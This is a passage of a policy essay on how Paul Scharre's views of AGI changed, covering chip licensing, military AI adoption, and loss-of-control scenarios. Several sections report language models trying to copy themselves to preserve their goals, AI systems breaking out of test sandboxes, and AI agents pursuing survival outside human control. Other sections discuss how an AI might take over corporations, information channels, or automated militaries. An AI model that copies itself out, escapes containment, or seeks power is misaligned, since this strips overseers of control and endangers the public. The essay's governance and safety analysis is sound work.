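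Scharre concluded that governments should prepare rules at once because policymaking is slower than AI progress, new models' abilities are hard to predict, and models spread quickly. Waiting for "concrete harms" would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

In *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, published that September, Scharre (2024) proposed a system modeled on the control of nuclear materials. Only authorized computing providers could acquire large numbers of advanced chips, and only licensed AI companies could use enough of them to train the most capable models. He thought a handful of countries could set this up because the most advanced chips came only from Taiwan, which depended on technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States to make them. He also wanted governments to give trusted researchers access to powerful models through a public computing service,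 and to build an international service for AI safety research, much as 23 nations collaborate on physics at CERN.

Scharre's own work shows a weakness in the comparison with uranium. Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but a finished model can be copied. He writes that once a company releases a model openly, anyone can modify it and quickly remove its guardrails. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a rival needs. If a model took 10,000 chips to train, and efficiency doubled every eight and a half months, about 1,400 of the same chips could train an equivalent model two years later. According to the CNAS report, limits on hardware would therefore probably slow the spread of dangerous abilities without stopping it. Countries cut off from better chips could still be only two or three years behind.

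Even so, a licensing system is a far stronger remedy than research grants and calmer rhetoric. Scharre probably would not have proposed one for technology he considered merely unreliable.

### AGI stops being a mirage

Scharre made his clearest statement on AGI in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers risks from AI. The interview appeared that December. Rodriguez asked whether he accepted the arguments that AGI could massively transform society in the next few decades. He answered that it was "kind of bonkers for people not to believe that", given what the technology had already done.

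His reason was that earlier objections had kept failing. For years people had said that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was hitting a wall. He said that it might, but that the prediction had been consistently wrong so far. He described a cycle in which a company releases a system with great fanfare, and critics find that it falls short of the hype and list what it can't do. Six or eight months later, another system "totally obliterates that criticism".

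Scharre had also reasoned from a track record in 2018. Narrow systems had kept succeeding at tasks that people thought required general intelligence, so he forecast more narrow systems and suggested that AGI might be a mirage. In 2025 he still expected recent trends to continue, but the trends had changed, which makes his shift easy to understand. As Scharre concludes, a run of progress is a good reason to expect more. But it does not establish how far the progress will go, and he had already seen one extrapolation fail.

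In 2018, Scharre called Armstrong's guess of an 80 percent chance of AGI within a century as good as anyone else's. He later said that things he would once have guessed might happen by 2040 were already happening, though he did not name them or give a year for AGI. He was struck that even critics of AI now called AGI a decade away as if that were a long time, when he thought it was "really close".

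He also said that after about 15 years of work on these issues, he was continually surprised by the pace of progress, and that this concerned him a little. These surprises should probably have moved his expectations further, because a well-calibrated forecaster is surprised by late developments as well as early ones. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by fast progress has reason to expect the next development sooner than instinct suggests.

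Scharre's view had begun to change well before 2022. He told the Carnegie Council that he read the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in the late 1990s. Kurzweil's talk of neural networks coming to fruition seemed "wild-eyed and crazy" to him then, but some of it began to seem more real in the late 2000s, as robots became more autonomous. Looking back, he called many of the book's insights very prescient.

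Scharre changed his mind about the plausibility and timing of AGI, but he did not accept the idea of an intelligence explosion. He told 80,000 Hours that in much writing on the subject, AGI arrives and then "magic happens", with a machine that improves itself within hours or weeks and can suddenly do anything. He said that physical constraints would still exist, and he wanted to know how exactly such events would unfold. In 2018 he had objected to the story's origins, calling it "almost too human". Asking for the missing steps is a better objection, because someone who believes in the explosion can try to supply them.

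### How the forecast of 2018 fared

Scharre's forecast of "tiny gods ruling over narrow dominions" was wrong about the form AI would take. His 2024 CNAS report is about "highly capable general-purpose AI models", with GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. A company could train one large model that handled both law and medicine to some degree, rather than building a separate system for each, and could then train a better model.

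Scharre's 2017 interview was more accurate than the book about the direction of AI, but no more accurate about the timing. He foresaw systems that learn across many domains but expected two decades of narrow AI first, and ChatGPT arrived about five years later. The CNAS primer had treated progress toward general-purpose AI as an open question, so its readers had less reason to be surprised than the book's readers did.

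Part of Scharre's 2018 forecast held up. He had said that advanced machines would be unlikely to think like people, and in *Four Battlegrounds*, as Nash quotes it, he repeats that AI systems "think differently". Large language models can write like people, but that does not show that they reach their answers in the same way. Scharre's mistake in 2018 was to treat this difference as a reason to doubt AGI. He stopped relying on the word "mirage" once general-purpose models existed.

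### The scary stuff

In 2025 Scharre, who made his name writing about autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that these weapons and drone swarms were concerning and that nations ought to agree on rules for them. But he said "that's not really the scary stuff," and was more afraid of AI that helped people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

He was particularly worried that AI seemed to "democratise violence" at very extreme scales. A swarm of military robots needs an organization that can buy and maintain it, whereas a model that helps design a pathogen could put an extraordinary weapon within reach of a small group, especially once such models are open to anyone. Meanwhile, societies were connecting power grids, water treatment plants and other essential systems to networks that attackers could disrupt.

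Scharre thought the catastrophic outcomes were "probably not likely", but he gave no probability. He asked himself how likely it was that somebody would make a biological weapon that killed millions or even billions of people, and answered, "I don't know." His argument does not depend on the probability being high. To use invented figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a billion people means an expected toll of a million. That would justify a great deal of caution, although the result depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

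These dangers are close to existential in scale, but they do not involve a machine pursuing its own goals. People choose the target, and the AI may do exactly what they ask. In 2025, as in *Killer Apps*, the worst threat on Scharre's list came from humans. He had already ranked autonomous weapons in cyberspace above those on the ground in 2018. Biological weapons had become much more prominent, though he had already named them alongside cyber and chemical weapons in his 2024 essay on chips. This was mostly a change of emphasis, and he could become more frightened of AI without taking a robot uprising more seriously as a near-term danger.

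### Faster, and slower

In March 2026, Scharre wrote that the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department, needed to "move faster to adopt AI" (Scharre, 2026). He blamed bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change, and rejected the idea that policies or worries about ethics were holding the department back. He approved of the Pentagon's focus on speed, but added that its processes for making sure that AI works as intended "will need to catch up".

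This fits *Four Battlegrounds* well but is harder to reconcile with *Killer Apps*. If assurance has to catch up, the military is already adopting systems before they are adequately tested, which is what he feared in 2019. Scharre might reply that slow purchasing does not make a weapon any safer, and that the military can cut paperwork without cutting tests. That is true, but a department under pressure to hurry may cut both.

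Six months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom", the process that Scharre had described among governments seven years before. A government could follow both Amodei's proposal and Scharre's, though they sound like opposites, because Scharre was writing about how quickly a military should use AI and Amodei about how quickly companies should make it more powerful.

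## Where Scharre disagrees with others about losing control of AI

By late 2025 Scharre believed that AGI could transform society within decades, but he and many others who shared this belief disagreed about what would follow. He also disagreed with people in Washington who found the subject silly. In both arguments he wanted people to work out how a catastrophe would unfold, as they do when planning for a war.

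### From self-improvement to power

Scharre objects to stories in which an AI reprograms itself, becomes superintelligent, builds robot factories and takes over the world. He told 80,000 Hours that when anyone asks how the later steps would work, the answer is in effect that a superintelligence would figure them out.

His comments on drones in the same interview help to explain his objection. Copying a drone's software costs almost nothing, but somebody still has to build each drone, get it to the front and maintain it. Organizations are slow too, and Scharre put the US military "charitably" five years behind the frontier of AI, and perhaps ten. He thought it might take several decades for war to become too fast for people to control, mainly because militaries are slow to adopt new technology.

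Others expect much faster change. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. The reason given is that AI is already speeding up research, which could set off a runaway loop.

Even if AI speeds up research, the time needed to run experiments could limit the gain. Suppose researchers spend four-fifths of a project thinking and writing code, and one-fifth waiting for computers to run experiments. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would make research at most five times faster, because the waiting would remain. To go faster, it would need fewer experiments or more computers. Physical limits like this can slow an intelligence explosion without making it harmless, since five years of progress would still happen in one.

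Scharre's complaint about missing steps is fair against many writers, but less so against the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues supplement their story with separate analyses of takeoff, computing power and economics. They may be wrong, but critics can check their analyses. They recall predicting in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, that the race to build superhuman AI would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

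The forecasts Croxton reports are also about ability, whereas Scharre asks how ability becomes power. Both sides could be right if a superintelligence arrives in 2027 and robot factories take another decade. But the delays Scharre describes affect organizations that have to decide to use AI, and an AI acting without permission would not have to wait for the Pentagon to buy it. Scharre also expects AI to change cyberwarfare much faster than physical warfare. Physical limits are therefore a good reason to doubt stories about sudden robot armies, but they offer little reassurance about AI that acts through software.

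### Tanks, companies and information

Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, asked Scharre whether highly automated command could help a small group, or an AI with its own goals, seize power, since either would need fewer people to cooperate. Scharre agreed the effect was real but was unsure how strong it would be. He said dictators need people, and some have fallen because their troops refused to fire on protesters. With enough autonomous weapons, some of the governments that fell in Eastern Europe in 1989 might have held on longer.

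He was more doubtful about a coup by one person or an AI, and asked "How would that work exactly?" He thought it would probably require a more digitally connected world and far more automated armed forces. He worried more that a small group or an AI might take control of already powerful corporations and use them to gain political power. He also worried about control of information. People staging a coup in the 20th century would seize the radio station, but today they might want a social media platform, where the public cannot see how the algorithms promote content. AI models are even harder to inspect, because the companies that make them don't fully understand why they produce what they do.

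There is some evidence that power is moving toward AI companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), foreign policy experts predicted how AI and its governance would look in 2035. They disagreed about most things, but almost all agreed that AI labs were already gaining power relative to the public sector. Csernatoni (2026) adds in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* that the companies have considerable power to define the risks of their own systems and set the terms on which outsiders examine them.

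This evidence is about companies that people run, and it does not show that an AI could take one over. Scharre asks for the exact steps of a military coup, but he neither asks for nor explains the steps of a corporate one. An AI would have to get past all the directors, banks, auditors and courts that a company deals with, or persuade them to cooperate.

Scharre's own work also gives a good reason to take the military route seriously. He expects strong competitive pressure to remove people from at least some decisions in war, and the people replaced by machines would include soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. In several decades, he therefore expects roughly the kind of highly automated forces that a coup would require. His view makes most sense as a claim about timing. If superintelligence arrives as early as 2027, armies will still consist mostly of people, and companies and information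 will be easier targets, but the tanks may be automated by the time AGI arrives if it takes decades.

Holding power might be easier than seizing it. Rodriguez raised an argument by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI could enable forms of authoritarian rule that are very hard to dislodge. Scharre said he had counted roughly 200 cameras across Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and concluded that they were there to prevent protests rather than to identify protesters. He was sure that technology would give authoritarian governments more control than ever, but said he did not know whether it could make their rule permanent.

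### Software that spreads by itself

Scharre takes AI that copies itself and adapts on its own more seriously than other kinds of runaway AI. In October 2025 he said that most of the pieces already existed. Programs that copy themselves from computer to computer go back to the Morris worm of the 1980s, and criminals already use networks of hijacked machines to gather computing power. Until then, people had made every improvement to such programs by hand. Investigators fighting the Conficker worm, for example, faced one variant after another, each designed by a person. An AI might adapt by itself, and Scharre compared the result to the successive variants of Covid.

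Language models had occasionally tried to copy themselves in ways that would preserve their goals. Scharre said "they're just not good enough" at software engineering to succeed. He was certain they would improve but did not know when.

Less than a year later, AI systems had begun to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments in which people test them. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) treats these breakouts as a national security issue. After that summer's mishaps, Panda wrote in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that existing systems had crossed important thresholds of ability.

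Scharre described software that not only escapes a sandbox but also spreads, which requires finding new computers to run on. A 1980s worm could run on the ordinary computers it infected, but the largest language models need expensive specialized chips, so most computers they might break into could not run them.

An AI that breaks out of its sandbox is not necessarily trying to survive or multiply, since it might have left only because that was a way to finish its task. The breakout is still a bad sign for control, because a sandbox is meant to contain whatever goes wrong inside it.

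The best argument against Scharre's fear is that AI's skill with code also helps defenders. Whoever finds a flaw usually knows how to fix it, and an AI that writes better code leaves fewer flaws to find. Scharre accepts both points and thinks good analysts disagree about which side will gain more, but he replies that people often fail to install fixes that already exist. Attackers may also be more willing to take risks. A criminal can release an AI without knowing exactly what it will do, while a company may hesitate to let one act freely on its own network.

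Some of Scharre's colleagues went further than he had. In late October 2026, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers published CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, which is about AI agents that operate outside human control and "pursue open-ended, evolving survival" (quoted in Hermes, *Guilty On Two Counts*, 2026).

### Whether Washington should take it seriously

In October 2025 Scharre said ideas like these still sounded "kind of sci-fi" to most people in national security. He found this strange, because they spend much of their time on hypothetical disasters. He said people would take the work very seriously if he studied a years-long war between the United States and China with limited use of nuclear weapons, but if he described an AI agent that escaped from a lab, spread across the internet and took down the power grid, they would tell him he was "watching too many movies."

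Scharre recalled that fifteen years earlier, people had also said autonomous weapons and drone swarms sounded like science fiction. Officials now take both seriously, and he expected opinion on AI to change too. The comparison is encouraging but proves little, since many ideas that once sounded like science fiction still do. It does show that officials can take a threat seriously before it fully exists. Scharre noted that people were still flying most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, and that the drones were not really working together as a swarm.

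Scharre could not fully explain the resistance, but he suspected that people find it hard to think in a grounded way about machines overtaking human intelligence. Some reject the possibility outright, while others hear claims that a superintelligence could do anything and dismiss the whole subject as nonsense. If so, vague stories of takeover make it easier for officials to ignore the plausible ones.

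Washington may already have been less dismissive than Scharre suggested. A month before the interview, policymakers met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI and possible loss-of-control scenarios, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues noted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that the subject had appeared in California's Senate Bill 53 and in a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley had helped introduce.

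Clearer signs of interest had appeared by September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. But "dozens" is a count, not a share, so it is a poor guide to how common the view is. People who already worry about AI may also be more willing to answer such a survey. Verman and Karlen (2026), in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey Findings*, discuss what is probably the same survey, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Future of Life Institute. The latter campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and helped organize the meeting in the Capitol, so the survey and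 the meeting are not entirely independent signs of interest.

Still, a 10 percent chance would be ample reason to plan. Governments prepare for nuclear war without thinking it likely, and some specialists in nuclear strategy have begun to connect it with losing control of AI. Panda considers whether an AI outside human control could set off a war between two nuclear powers, as strategists usually imagine a smaller state or a terrorist group doing. Panda calls this a plausible near-term problem, but subtitles the essay "Humor me for a second", which suggests that Scharre was right about how such ideas sound.

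By that autumn, AGI was no longer the "dirty word" Scharre had called it a year earlier, at least at CNAS, an established Washington think tank. In late August CNAS published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, on how AGI could shape competition between the United States and China. Scharre's own report *The AGI Moment*, now among CNAS's *Featured Reports*, followed on September 21, a month before *Sovereign Agents*.

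The change drew criticism from The Intercept, which argued in September 2026 that talk of doomsday distracts from the real military dangers of AI. Officials have limited time, and a company that warns of a distant superintelligence may prefer discussing that to answering questions about the weapons its models already help guide. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes the middle position that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become an excuse for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

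The charge of distraction is weaker against Scharre than against a company. He has spent most of his career on the military dangers, and in the same interview he discussed at length how autonomous weapons might kill civilians or escalate a crisis. He pointed out that people who see a machine do one task well tend to trust it with another, as some early users of self-driving cars did before fatal crashes. That mistake is dangerous with drones and with much more capable AI, and careful testing helps in both cases. But the two subjects compete for money and attention, and Scharre's remark that autonomous weapons are "not really the scary stuff" could encourage the neglect that The Intercept fears.

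### Breakers, norms and chips

Scharre still prefers the human circuit breaker to other technical remedies. He assumes accidents will happen and wants to limit how bad they can get. The breakouts of 2026 support that assumption, but they are also a warning that the limits can fail.

But Scharre said early in the interview that there was "no good way" to copy the stock market's circuit breakers in warfare. An exchange can halt all trading, but nobody can make both sides in a war stop. A military can only limit its own machines, and it will be reluctant to do so if the enemy's machines keep operating. So a circuit breaker protects better against one side's accidents than against escalation between two sides' machines.

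To reduce that second danger, Scharre suggests that rivals agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement about incidents at sea. He admits that such rules would probably not hold once a war started, but they are meant to keep a peacetime dispute from becoming a war.

Scharre suggests comparing two AI systems with different algorithms and training data for nuclear warning, where the United States wants two independent ways to detect a missile launch. If each system wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 checks and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together about once in a million checks, but if they share a blind spot, that could rise to nearly once in 1,000.

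Scharre wants leading labs to show others how they guard against agents that deceive people or copy themselves out of the lab. He compares this to the way the United States encourages other countries to check new weapons against the laws of war. One country can begin without waiting for its rivals, and the lessons will matter widely because, as he put it, "today's frontier system is tomorrow's commodity system." But nobody would be required to act on those lessons. Richards and Arrington respond to the breakouts by arguing for independent oversight, so that companies are not left to judge their own precautions.

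In his 2024 CNAS report, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, and an essay on chips that year, Scharre proposed letting only authorized companies operate large numbers of advanced chips. A breaker inside an AI is of little use if the fault lies in the AI, or if a copy is running where its owners can't reach it. Because a large model has to run on somebody's chips, the authorized companies would be natural places for a breaker that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Scharre designed the proposal mainly to control who could train powerful models, so regulators would have to extend it to the computers that run them.
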